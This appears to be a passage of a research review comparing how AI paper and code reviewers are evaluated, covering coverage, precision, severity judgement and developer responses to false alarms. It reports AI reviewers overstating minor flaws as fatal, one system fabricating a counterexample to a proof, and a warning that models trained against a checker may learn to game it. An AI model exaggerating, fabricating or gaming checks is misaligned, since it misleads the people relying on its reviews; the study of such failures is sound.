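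GPT-5.2 has the lowest match precision, below that of a much smaller and older model. Li and colleagues attribute the low precision of GPT-5.2 and Claude to broader, more detailed critiques and call it a reasonable trade-off. They may be right, but they did not check whether the unmatched weaknesses were real. The models also did not see the papers' appendices or related-work sections, so some of their complaints about missing material could well be false. In the expert study, GPT-5.2 could read the supplementary files, and the scientists judged 86% of its concerns correct. The two studies used different papers, instructions and matchers, so we can't tell how much of the gap between a match precision of 0.19 and 86% correctness comes from valid concerns that the human reviewers missed.

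Li and colleagues defend their coverage measure, Max-Recall, with the finding that models with higher Max-Recall on weaknesses also predicted human ratings more accurately. The correlation between Max-Recall and rating error was −0.78, while precision had no similarly clear relationship. This is good evidence that Max-Recall captures agreement with human judgment, but it provides little evidence about valid concerns that the humans overlooked, because those could not have influenced their ratings.

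### Would unmatched concerns in longer lists be as good?

The 81.8% figure comes from reviews of at most five concerns. The models were instructed to put the most important concerns first, avoid speculation when uncertain, and check every concern before including it. Reviews averaged 4.2 concerns, 26% of them unmatched, so each contained only about one unmatched concern. The scientists were therefore rating points that a model had ranked among the five most important, and those ratings may not apply to the thirtieth concern on a long list.

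Kim and colleagues describe the five-concern cap as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, since the human reviewers had no limit. But the cap favored the AI reviewers on average quality, because they had to stop before reaching their minor complaints, while the human reviewers' minor complaints lowered their averages.

 They do acknowledge that a larger allowance would change the number of concerns.

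The evidence on longer lists is mixed. In the benchmark released with the study, GPT-5.4 kept its precision when a higher cap let it write 7.4 concerns per paper instead of 3.6. But a tool built on Claude Opus 4.7 that wrote 18.6 concerns per paper was less precise than a version of Kim and colleagues' reviewer that used the same model and wrote 4.7. An AI judge made these assessments, and such judges can be too lenient. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a judge, it accepted 13 of the 36 concerns that both scientists had rejected. Ten of the 13 came from AI reviewers, whose precise technical language seems to have made wrong claims more convincing.

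In D'Arcy and colleagues' test of MARG, authors judged longer lists directly and rated nearly half of the comments as bad. MARG used GPT-4, so a current model would probably do better, but the result shows that a long list can contain far more poor comments than the expert study found in short ones.

Match precision does not measure whether unmatched comments are correct. Wu's panels of ten left an average of 29 comments per paper unmatched. If 81.8% of those were correct, an author would have to read about five wrong ones, compared with 14 or 15 if only half were correct. Match precision would be 0.69 in both cases.

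## Do reviewers that cover more concerns know which ones matter?

A long review is easier to use if it separates the problems an author has to fix from optional ones. Coverage doesn't measure this, because a concern counts as covered whether the reviewer presents it as a fatal error or a detail. In AAAI's survey, participants found AI reviews more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues. *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, by Ming Jin, traces what happened to each human concern after the authors replied. The two configurations with the best coverage in that test found as many reasons to reject the accepted papers as the rejected ones.

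### The match graph

At the conferences Jin studied, a senior reviewer called the area chair writes the meta-review after reading the authors' replies and the discussion. Jin uses the meta-review's explanation of the decision as the reference for how much each concern mattered.

A language model extracts the human concerns from the record and rates each one as fatal, major, moderate or minor, based on how the reviewers first stated it. It also labels how the area chair later treated the concern. A *decisive blocker* was a reason for rejecting the paper. An *accepted limitation* is a real weakness that did not prevent acceptance. A *resolved* concern is one that the authors visibly fixed, or answered to the satisfaction of a reviewer or the area chair. Further labels cover concerns that the area chair left open, dismissed, came to see as a feature or did not mention.

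The model then lists the concerns in the AI review, rates their severity, and marks a concern as decisive if the review presents it as a reason to reject the paper. Jin calls the links between matching concerns on the two lists a match graph. A match is exact if fixing either problem would also fix the other, and partial if the two concerns share an issue but differ in scope. For instance, a request for more benchmarks partially matches a request for more benchmarks, statistical tests and an error analysis. A human concern counts as covered if it has an exact or partial match.

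By Jin's definition, an accepted paper has no decisive blockers, since the area chair accepted it despite its problems. A system that treats a concern about such a paper as decisive is therefore overstating it, at least by the area chair's standard. The false decisive rate measures how often this happens on accepted papers:

false decisive rate = (concerns marked decisive − excused concerns) ÷ all concerns the system raised.

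Jin excuses a decisive concern if it matches one that the authors resolved in the discussion but had not fixed in the version the system read. Suppose a system raises six concerns about an accepted paper and calls three of them decisive. If one of those three is excused, two remain, and the system's rate is 2/6, or 33%. Because the rate divides by all the concerns, a system can also lower it by adding concerns that it doesn't call decisive.

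### Four systems on 48 papers

Jin tested four public systems on 48 papers about AI safety and alignment from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025. Half of the papers had been accepted. The human reviews contained 670 concerns, including 79 decisive blockers.

System L is the single-prompt method of Liang and colleagues. System A is the reviewer from The AI Scientist, a program that carries out and writes up research automatically. System O is OpenAIReview, from a research group in Chicago. System M is MARG, the multi-agent reviewer of D'Arcy and colleagues. Jin ran L, A and O on Claude Opus, and L, A and M on the older GPT-4o. Each of these six configurations reviewed every paper three times.

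In the table, coverage and the share of blockers covered are for rejected papers.

| Configuration | Concerns per paper | Coverage | Decisive blockers covered | Marked decisive, rejected papers | False decisive rate, accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, Opus | 10.6 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 52% | 49% |
| A, Opus | 11.5 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 37% | 36% |
| O, Opus | 8.3 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 40% | 37% |
| L, GPT-4o | 5.2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 34% | 25% |
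| A, GPT-4o | 4.8 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 60% | 55% |
| M, GPT-4o | 10.1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 21% | 10% |

System L on Opus tied for the highest coverage, but its reviews barely indicate how serious a paper's problems are. It raised roughly five decisive concerns per paper, whether accepted or rejected. The area chairs saw an average of 3.3 decisive blockers in a rejected paper and none in an accepted one. This difference should have been easy to detect, because the systems read the final versions of the accepted papers, in which the authors had already fixed some of the problems.

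Even on rejected papers, only a third of the concerns that System L on Opus treated as decisive matched an actual blocker, and the best configuration reached 36%. System A is the only one of the four systems that states a decision, and on Opus it recommended accepting 8% of the accepted papers.

List length alone doesn't explain coverage. System M raised 10.1 concerns per paper and covered 0.27 of the human ones, while System L on Opus raised 10.6 and covered 0.44. Those two differ in both model and method, but System L on GPT-4o, the same model System M uses, covered nearly as much as System M (0.25) with about half as many concerns. System O raised 8.3 concerns and covered only 0.17, because it concentrated on notation, formal details and numerical consistency. On one rejected paper, it missed all three blockers about the paper's content, while System A on Opus caught all three.

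Replacing GPT-4o with Opus improved coverage in both Systems L and A, but it made System L worse at judging which concerns matter and System A better. Both systems raised about twice as many concerns and covered about twice as many human ones. System L's false decisive rate rose from 25% to 49%, while System A's fell from 55% to 36%.

The systems had some ability to rank their own concerns. On rejected papers, System L on Opus caught 68% of the blockers with its whole list and 35% with its three most severe concerns. Three concerns picked at random from a list of ten would have caught only about 20%, so within one paper its severity ratings contain some information about what mattered to the area chair. But on accepted papers, 91% of its top three concerns were false decisive ones, so it seems to have had very little ability to recognize when even the worst problem was not bad enough for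 rejection.

### How minor concerns hide poor judgement

System M looks much better, with a false decisive rate of only 10%. Jin found that part of this advantage came from dilution, because the system also raised many concerns that it did not treat as decisive. When Jin recalculated the rate for the three most severe concerns in each review, which are the ones a busy author is likely to act on, it rose to 28%.

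System L on GPT-4o is the most useful comparison because it runs on the same model. The third column of the next table is the number of concerns multiplied by the rate.

| On accepted papers | Concerns per paper | False decisive concerns per paper | Rate, whole review | Rate, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System M | 10.8 | 1.1 | 10% | 28% |
| System L, GPT-4o | 5.3 | 1.3 | 25% | 38% |

An author would get about one false decisive concern per review from either system. System M's rate over the whole review is less than half the other system's, mainly because its reviews raise twice as many concerns.

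Some increase in the top three is unavoidable, since Jin selects them by severity and decisive concerns tend to be severe. The rate rose for all six configurations, and System M still had the lowest rate at every length. So its caution is partly real, but it also leads the system to miss decisive blockers. System M covered only 31% of them on rejected papers, less than half as many as System L on Opus.

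Dilution is a serious problem for any score that averages over a whole list. A developer could lower the false decisive rate by adding harmless remarks about notation, and some of those remarks might also match human concerns and raise coverage. Both scores would then improve, but the author would still receive the same exaggerated warning.

### A moderate concern restated as fatal

One of the accepted papers proposed a new metric. A human reviewer objected that the metric "lacks formal validation of its estimator", the formula that computes it from data. The concern was moderate, and the authors resolved it. System L on Opus wrote that the estimator "does not approximate the theoretical quantity it claims to measure", and Jin's procedure classified this criticism as fatal and decisive.

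The human reviewer said the authors hadn't yet shown that the estimator worked, while the system said it didn't work. If the authors proved that the estimator was sound, they would answer both objections, so the two concerns match and the human one counts as covered. The system therefore gets the same credit as a reviewer that described the problem accurately.

Wu weights coverage only by how serious the human concern was, so the weighting doesn't capture a machine's exaggeration of its own concern. The false decisive rate does, because it uses the machine's rating of that concern.

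Jin looked at matches with resolved concerns whose fix was visible in the paper and counted how often the AI review still presented the problem as fatal or major. This happened in 34% of matches for System M and between 60% and 70% for the other five configurations, but these estimates are imprecise because each rests on few matches.

The errors go in both directions. In one run, System A covered 64% of the human concerns about an accepted paper, and only a quarter of its own concerns were unmatched. It still recommended rejection because it had exaggerated a minor point about presentation, and it also played down a major point about method. In a separate check of 219 matched pairs, the machine's severity rating equalled the human one in 38% of cases, was lower in 44% and was higher in 17%. Jin did not break this sample down by system, so it may not be typical of the four. But it suggests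 that AI reviewers are unreliable about severity in general, and that understatement is also a problem, though a less visible one than exaggeration.

### Unmatched concerns and the limits of the test

Between 42% and 83% of the concerns that the systems raised about accepted papers matched no human concern. Jin had two annotators rate 200 unmatched concerns, and a person settled their 19 disagreements. Jin reports that many were legitimate problems that the human reviewers had not raised, but gives no percentage. The rated concerns came from a system other than the four in the study, so the result is only suggestive for those four. The expert ratings collected by Kim and colleagues are much stronger evidence on this point.

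Some unmatched concerns can do much more harm than others. On one highly rated accepted paper, System L mostly added plausible suggestions, such as asking whether the method would scale to longer tasks. System O claimed that a proof contained an algebraic error and supported this with a counterexample that Jin describes as fabricated. An author can easily ignore an unnecessary suggestion but may need hours to check a false claim about a proof.

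The false decisive rates depend heavily on a language model's interpretation of the reviews. Systems L, A and O don't label their concerns by severity, so the model inferred it from the reviews' layout and wording. System L's prompt asks for a section headed "Potential reasons for rejection" on every paper, and the model treated concerns in that section as decisive. Some of System L's apparent inability to tell accepted papers from rejected ones may therefore come from its template. The template can't explain all of it, since the same prompt gave a rate of 25% with GPT-4o and 49% with Opus.

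Coverage also depends on what counts as a match. In a sample of matches, it fell from 0.33 to 0.15 when Jin counted only exact matches. The share of decisive blockers covered fell from 0.58 to 0.27, but stayed higher than overall coverage.

All 48 papers come from one field, and Jin chose papers with clear decisions and well-explained meta-reviews, so results might differ in other fields or for borderline papers. The systems also read final versions of the accepted papers but mostly original submissions of the rejected ones, so a difference between the two groups could reflect the editing as well as the quality of the research.

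The area chair can also be wrong. If an accepted paper has a serious error that everyone missed or underestimated, a system that labels it decisive is right but still gets a worse score. This probably explains some of the "false" decisive concerns, but it is unlikely to explain five per paper, the average for System L on Opus.

### Do reviewers put the major flaws first?

Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a different reference. They collect every flaw that any human or AI reviewer raised about a paper, have a language model check each one against the paper's text, and discard those it finds invalid. The model classifies the rest as critical or minor. The current version covers 600 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and compares human reviews with those of five automated reviewers.

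Their ordering score rewards a reviewer for putting critical flaws before minor ones. A critical flaw has a weight of 2 and a minor flaw a weight of 1. The score divides each weight by log₂(p + 1), where p is the flaw's position in the review, so early flaws count for more. It then adds up the results and divides by the total for the best possible order. Suppose a review raises four valid flaws in the order minor, critical, minor, critical:

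1/log₂2 + 2/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 + 2/log₂5 = 3.623.

With both critical flaws first, the total would be 4.193, so the score is 3.623/4.193, or 0.864.

An earlier version of the study, from May 2026, used 1,000 papers and reported an average ordering score of about 0.97 for the human reviewers and for all five systems. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues concluded that ranking flaws was "a solved problem for modern LLMs". The score is too lenient to support that conclusion. In the four-flaw example, even the worst order, with both minor flaws first, scores 0.83, and a random order scores 0.92 on average. A review that starts with a critical flaw and then alternates between the two types scores 0.97, the same as the average reviewer. A review whose valid flaws are all critical or all minor gets a perfect score whatever order they are in.

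The ordering score also ignores how the reviewer describes each flaw. System L's claim that the estimator was fundamentally wrong would not lower its score if the claim came in the right place. *PRISM* and Jin's study are therefore compatible, because reviewers may usually mention the bigger problems first and still describe most of them as reasons for rejection.

The May version has more informative results on which flaws the reviewers found. Reviewer2, which writes questions about a paper and then answers them, caught 59% of the critical flaws and 46% of the minor ones, compared with 34% and 28% for human reviewers. TreeReview, which breaks the review into a tree of smaller questions, caught 27% of the critical flaws and 33% of the minor ones. The share of its supporting arguments devoted to clarity and presentation was more than twice that of the human reviewers.

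Reviewer2 leads partly because its lists are long. Every valid flaw a reviewer raises goes into the pool, so that reviewer automatically covers it, while any reviewer that missed it loses coverage. Still, the model that checked the flaws rejected only about 3% of Reviewer2's as invalid, compared with about 19% for another system, CycleReviewer, so the additional flaws were not mostly invented.

The May version also states that no reviewer, human or machine, invented a critical flaw. This offers little reassurance, because the checking model was told to rate a flaw's severity only if the flaw was valid, so an invented flaw had little chance of being classed as critical. The procedure could overlook an error like System O's fabricated counterexample.

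Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues also compared accepted with rejected papers, and in the current version they report that only the human reviews' scores differ between the two groups. In the May version, the share of critical flaws that human reviewers caught was about five percentage points lower on accepted papers. Of the thirty differences they tested for the automated reviewers, only one was statistically significant. This agrees with Jin's finding that most systems responded much the same way to accepted and rejected papers.

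The agreement is weaker than it looks. Reviewer2's coverage of critical flaws differed by almost six points between the two groups, slightly more than the human reviewers' did. The difference was not significant because Reviewer2's results varied about twice as much from paper to paper. The acceptance decisions are also noisy. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues cite a NeurIPS experiment suggesting that up to 23% of decisions might change with different reviewers. So some automated reviewers may respond to a paper's quality more than this comparison can detect.

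## What happens in code review, where developers can ignore the tool?

To change a shared program, programmers submit a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues examine before they become part of the project. An automated reviewer posts separate comments on particular lines of the pull request. The developer can fix the code, reply or ignore the comment, but even a rejected comment takes time to read and check.

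Code review is a useful test of over-generation because the project's history shows whether the code changed after each comment. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, a reviewer can also suggest an exact edit for the author to accept. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) measures how often developers adopt such edits from people and from AI agents. These records don't prove whether a comment was right, since developers can make needless edits and overlook real bugs. But they are evidence of usefulness that doesn't depend on what other reviewers wrote.

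### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI runs it on every pull request in its own projects, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some coverage for precision, because they expected developers to bypass a slow or noisy reviewer. They want comments that maximise this expression:

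net value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verify − P(incorrect) × C_false

C_saved is the cost that a correct comment saves, C_verify is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false is the damage from a false alarm. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, it breaks even when

p × C_saved − C_verify − (1 − p) × C_false = 0,

which rearranges to

p = (C_verify + C_false) / (C_saved + C_false).

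A comment is worth posting if its probability of being correct is above this value. If checking takes no effort, the threshold reduces to C / (B + C), where B is what a reader gains from a good concern and C is what they lose on a bad one.

Suppose a developer takes ten minutes to check a comment and loses another five minutes of concentration if it is a false alarm. The break-even probability then depends on how much time a correct comment would save.

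| Problem | Minutes saved if correct | Break-even probability | Net value at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug that would take a day to trace later | 480 | 15 ÷ 485 = 0.03 | +227.5 minutes |
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 15 ÷ 65 = 0.23 | +17.5 minutes |
| Small flaw | 15 | 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 | −5 minutes |
| Harmless inconsistency | 5 | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 | −10 minutes |

The harmless inconsistency isn't worth reporting even if the reviewer is certain of it. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correct style comments, such as pointing out a typo in a private research notebook. But a severe bug is worth reporting even at 3% confidence. The expression therefore doesn't always favour short lists, and a team working on security-critical code might reasonably want many doubtful comments.

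The time needed for checking is hard to predict. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes several occasions when a comment looked wrong, but an hour of study showed it was right. With an hour of checking, the break-even probability for the ordinary bug rises to 65 ÷ 65, or 1. A developer who gives up after two minutes avoids most of that checking time but gets no benefit from the correct comment.

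Developers can adjust how much the reviewer reports. They can tell it to report only the most serious faults that it is sure will break the code, or at the other extreme to "share as many findings as possible". The cautious setting gives higher precision but lower coverage than the permissive one. A project can also keep its preferences in an instruction file alongside the code.

Earlier automated code reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. In OpenAI's human evaluation, GPT-5 found many important problems with this limited view but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and special training for code review improved the results further. These judgments are less certain than they sound, because Trębacz found that even very experienced engineers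 struggled to assess comments on code they didn't maintain.

In deployment at OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. On pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, the reviewer comments on only 36%, and 46% of those comments lead to a change. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments are positive. OpenAI sells this product and has an incentive to publish good figures, but a reviewer that leaves most Codex-written pull requests without a comment clearly isn't listing everything it can.

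The 52.7% doesn't show whether OpenAI chose the right balance. It is well above the 0.23 threshold for an ordinary bug, but that threshold applies to the least certain comment the reviewer posts, while 52.7% is an average over all of them. The average also leaves out the bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged pull requests now need a later fix, but they give no numbers.

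Trębacz and colleagues also tested how coverage changes with the amount of computation, using problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even a little computation recovered a large share of the serious problems, and more mostly reduced false alarms. They acknowledge that this test can't show whether any new findings are correct.

### Why a training checker can be more sensitive

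OpenAI also uses automated checks as a reward when it trains models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. A training check can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer has to infer the developer's intent, often from an incomplete description.

The net-value expression helps explain the difference. In training, a false alarm only lowers the reward for one attempt among many, and no developer spends ten minutes checking it. In deployment, each false alarm takes a developer's time and makes the next comment less credible.

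A training check can be too sensitive. Random false alarms largely cancel out over many attempts, but if the check always penalises a harmless kind of code, the model can learn to avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the model may start writing overly cautious or stylised code to pass the check, so they train the deployed reviewer as a separate task. Their argument is plausible, but they report no experiment comparing a shared checker with separate ones.

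### CR-Bench and the cost of looking again

OpenAI's figures come from its own product. Academic benchmarks allow comparisons between tools, though most again depend on a list of known problems. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, built their benchmark from bugs that people reported after the code was in use. They traced the lines that each bug's fix removed back to the pull request that had introduced them. They kept a bug only if it came from a single pull request and a language model judged that a careful review could have caught it. The main test set has 174 pull requests, each with one known bug.

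A judge model classifies each comment as identifying the known bug, making another valid suggestion, or noise. Pereira and colleagues call the share of comments in the first two categories the usefulness rate. This rate is close to validity, although the judge model decides what is valid.

The March 2026 study compared a single pass over the changed lines with Reflexion, in which the model rereads its review several times and looks for bugs it missed. Reflexion found more bugs, but a much larger share of its output was noise. In November, the same group published a new version, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), in which Reflexion improved both measures. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in both studies.

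| Reviewer | Bugs found, March | Useful comments, March | Bugs found, November | Useful comments, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 83.6% | 26.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 32.8% | 66.1% | 32.2% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18.4% | 74.3% | 21.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 27.6% | 47.7% | 28.2% | 78.5% |

The usefulness of the single-pass reviews hardly changed between the studies, but the Reflexion reviews gained 23 and 31 points. A generally more lenient judge would probably have raised both, so the Reflexion reviews themselves may have improved, perhaps because the prompts were different. Whatever the cause, asking a model to look again does not have to reduce precision as it did in March.

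It was not simply a matter of longer lists either. The March figures for coverage and match precision imply that GPT-5-mini's comments rose from about 910 to 1,500 with Reflexion, but GPT-5.2's fell from about 1,320 to 1,120. GPT-5.2 wrote fewer comments and more of them were noise. (This calculation assumes one matching comment for each bug found.)

The November study also tested how much the results depend on the judge. GPT-5.4 rated 97.5% of GPT-5-mini's Reflexion comments useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated only 41.7% of them useful. The judge's instructions mattered just as much. When GPT-5.4 judged GPT-5.2's single-pass comments, it rated 99.1% useful with the standard prompt and 35.4% with one meant to be lenient. Reflexion stayed ahead on both measures with all three judges and all three prompts, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages. Human judges also disagreed.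 When three developers labelled 60 comments, each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of them.

Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. Averaged over the three judges, 78.0% of its comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, found 7.1% in a single pass, and only 53.3% of its comments were useful. Reviewers with similarly low coverage can therefore differ greatly in precision.

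### SWR-Bench and pull requests with nothing to find

Every pull request in CR-Bench contains a bug, so a reviewer is never right to post nothing. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects, half of them clean. In the other 500, human reviewers had asked for an average of 1.9 changes per pull request. To verify the clean ones, Zeng and colleagues removed those with problems that developers had fixed later, and had people check the rest. They counted every comment on a clean pull request as a false positive.

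In the table, each figure is an average over the two or three models that Zeng and colleagues tried with the tool.

| Tool | Comments per pull request | Coverage | Match precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-Review, detailed instructions | 1.5 | 24.1% | 15.4% |
| LLM-Review, simple prompt | 2.1 | 20.4% | 9.2% |
| SWR-Agent, can explore the project | 2.2 | 20.9% | 9.1% |
| CR-Agent, two agents in discussion | 2.8 | 18.1% | 6.2% |
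| Hybrid-Review, adds static-analysis reports | 6.4 | 20.0% | 2.8% |

PR-Review wrote the fewest comments and had the highest coverage. Hybrid-Review wrote more than four times as many comments but had lower coverage. It gave the model the raw output of static analysis, which scans code for likely bugs without running it, and most of the additional comments matched nothing. SWR-Agent could explore the whole project but did no better than the simple prompt, so access to the project isn't enough by itself. SWR-Agent ran on older models than OpenAI's reviewer and had no special training for code review, which may explain the different result.

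Match precision also depends heavily on the share of clean pull requests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PR-Review's match precision was 16.7% over the whole set, but 30% to 44% on pull requests with known problems. The same tool would have higher match precision on a project with fewer clean pull requests.

Zeng and colleagues inspected 100 of PR-Review's unmatched comments about how a program behaves to find out why they were wrong. In 48 of them, the tool had ignored the surrounding code. For example, it warned that an operation might fail because a variable could have the wrong type, although the same pull request had explicitly given the variable the right type. Another 17 treated any large edit as a risk, 16 were too vague to act on, and 13 did not account for the project's conventions.

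Zeng and colleagues have no category for real problems that the human reviewers missed. In the expert study of AI paper reviews, by contrast, scientists judged about 82% of the unmatched concerns correct. Automated code reviewers may be less accurate, but Zeng and colleagues were looking for the causes of errors and didn't separately test whether each comment was an error.

Their most encouraging result is that coverage can rise without a loss of precision. They ran PR-Review ten times on each pull request with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then had the model combine the ten reviews and discard suggestions that looked wrong. Compared with a single run, coverage rose from 13.9% to 30.4% and F1 from 15.3% to 21.9%. These figures imply a match precision of about 17% in both cases. Combining runs helped a lot because separate runs found quite different problems, though most of the improvement came from the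 first five runs.

### Tests in place of a matcher

Both of these benchmarks need a model to decide whether two comments describe the same problem. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by turning human comments into executable tests. Each test fails on the original code and passes once the problem that the human reviewer raised is fixed. The benchmark has 234 tests from 184 pull requests.

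The automated reviewer comments on the original code, and a separate coding agent revises the code using only those comments and the files under review. If the test for a human concern then passes, the reviewer gets credit for covering that concern. Before including a test, Zhang and colleagues checked that the coding agent could pass it when given the original human comment, so a later failure shouldn't just mean that the agent couldn't make the fix.

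The last column of the table divides the number of comments by the number of tests passed.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests passed | Comments per test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 18 |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 23 |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 10 |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 7 |

Claude Code has the highest coverage and Codex the lowest, but Codex makes far fewer comments for each human concern it covers. Claude Code's lead over Codex comes from the 192 tests that inspect the text of the code for a particular change. On the other 42, which run the program and check what it does, both passed 38.1%. For a team that cares mainly about faulty behaviour, Claude Code's additional comments gained nothing on this benchmark, though 42 tests are too few to be sure.

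The tests can also be stricter than a human reader. In one case, a reviewer asked for a database field with no length limit. Claude Code flagged the existing limit as too short but suggested raising it rather than removing it. The test requires an unlimited field, so Claude Code got no credit. The four tools together passed only 41.5% of the tests, and some of the failures probably come from differences like this one.

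In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% of them useful. The sample covers only six pull requests, and a comment counted as useful if it suggested any improvement, even one not worth a developer's time. Still, the result suggests that most comments that don't help with a human concern are not nonsense. The tools wrote more about unusual inputs and missing tests than human reviewers did, and less about design and documentation.

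Companies that sell code reviewers publish their own evaluations, often with much better results. GitHub, for instance, reports that 71% of comments from its Copilot reviewer are actionable. A seller can choose the pull requests, the competitors' settings and the definition of success, and has little reason to publish a comparison that it loses. DeepSource, which also sells a code reviewer, titled an article "Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins". These comparisons can show how a tool performs under favourable conditions, but they are weak evidence that it is better than its rivals.

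### Low coverage with confident mistakes

A study of instruction files gives a reason to doubt that a reviewer with low coverage is a careful one, though Codex's short lists and Gemini Code Assist's useful comments might suggest so. These files, with names such as AGENTS.md, tell coding agents how to behave in a project, for example which commands to run. A mistake in one can affect everything the agent does there, but no compiler or test will catch it.

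Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about such files in 446 pull requests. They gave three AI reviewers the same changes, along with the full project, and had two people judge whether each human concern appeared in the AI reviews. OpenCode covered 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together, the three covered 6.9%.

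The matching was strict, and about a third of the human concerns were requests to add something missing, which another reviewer might not have thought of either. Without a second human reviewer for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is specific to AI. The results by topic are more informative. The agents did relatively well on outdated statements and commands that wouldn't run, which they could check, but they caught only one of 146 complaints that a rule was too trivial to include and none of 38 about invented content.

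Short reviews explain part of Codex's low coverage, since 32% of its reviews had fewer than 600 characters. But sometimes an agent that missed a human concern said the opposite. In one project, a human reviewer objected that the instruction file mentioned a folder that didn't exist, while OpenCode praised the file for describing the folder structure correctly. In another, the authors had decided to support only a recent version of Python and to leave out graphics processors for now, and Codex recommended the opposite on both points.

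Yang and colleagues' third example is less convincing. A human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was the current version with long-term support, and both Codex and Claude Code called for an update to Java 25. Yang and colleagues call Java 25 an invented version, but it came out in September 2025 with long-term support. The agents were therefore right when tested in 2026, even if wrong for the date of the pull request.

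Yang and colleagues presented these cases as illustrations and did not measure precision, so we can't tell from the study how often the agents were wrong. The cases do show that a reviewer can miss nearly everything people noticed and still make confident mistakes. A team that wants precision has to measure it directly, because low coverage may just mean that the reviewer doesn't understand the work.

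### How developers respond to false alarms

Programmers were dealing with false alarms long before language models. Coverity, a company founded in the early 2000s, sold a static-analysis tool that reported possible bugs. *Everyone insane or what?* (mb and pm215, 2026), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, recalls the main lessons its creators later wrote about. The company considered a false-positive rate above 30% clearly bad and aimed for less than 20%. It chose to raise fewer false alarms even when that meant finding fewer bugs. The first few reports mattered most, because users who saw bad ones at the start tended to reject the whole tool.

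*On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) reviews studies of similar tools, which use static analysis to find security flaws. More than two thirds of the studies mention false positives as a problem for developers, nearly twice as many as mention poor output, the next most common complaint. Developers can spend hours tracing a reported flaw that doesn't exist, and then trust the tool less.

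In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one developer said that early versions of a review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". Of the developers surveyed, 56% reported dismissing or flagging inaccurate AI comments, and 45% often saw AI comments that the code's author had not responded to. Only 11% reported scaling back AI review because it was imprecise or badly presented, so most teams seem to tolerate some noise.

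When developers ignore some comments, an automated reviewer with higher coverage can end up showing them fewer real problems. Suppose one reviewer covers 60% of the real problems, but its false alarms have led developers to read only a third of its comments. Another covers 30%, and developers read 90% of its comments. If they choose which comments to read at random, they will see 20% of the problems with the first reviewer and 27% with the second. A benchmark that assumes every comment is read would rank the first reviewer far ahead.

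Public records make it difficult to tell how many comments developers ignore because the comments are wrong. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,791 comments from coding agents in 342 Python projects. Developers left 15,652 of them unresolved, and only 1,056 of those (7%) received a reply, so the rest have no recorded explanation. In a sample of 470 with replies, the most common reasons for rejecting a comment were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developer had made the choice on purpose. Resolved comments are ambiguous too, because a developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing the code.

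Cynthia and colleagues also found that developers were more likely to resolve a comment if it included a suggested edit, and less likely if it was long and complex. This fits the net-value expression, because a specific edit is quicker to check. So the share of comments developers act on partly measures how easy the comments are to handle, and a reviewer trained to raise that share might learn to focus on small, simple problems. Trębacz mentions a related risk, that OpenAI could give too much weight to what it can measure in practice and too little to the worst possible failures.

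Even correct comments can draw attention away from more important problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who reviewed code with the help of AI reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and didn't save time or feel more confident. The paper also describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer on average to close.

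A precise reviewer creates a different problem. It often leaves no comments, and Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat this as a guarantee that the code is safe. That would be a serious mistake with Gemini Code Assist, which missed about 92% of the known bugs in CR-Bench-v2.

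## Which scoring rules limit over-generation, and what do they distort?

A score that counted only coverage would favour a reviewer that lists every possible concern. Counting only false alarms would instead favour one like Gemini Code Assist, which wrote mostly useful comments but missed nearly all the known bugs. Researchers have tried to avoid both outcomes by measuring validity alongside coverage, capping the number of concerns, planting errors in papers and penalising false alarms. These rules limit padding, but a reviewer can still raise its score under any of them without becoming more useful.

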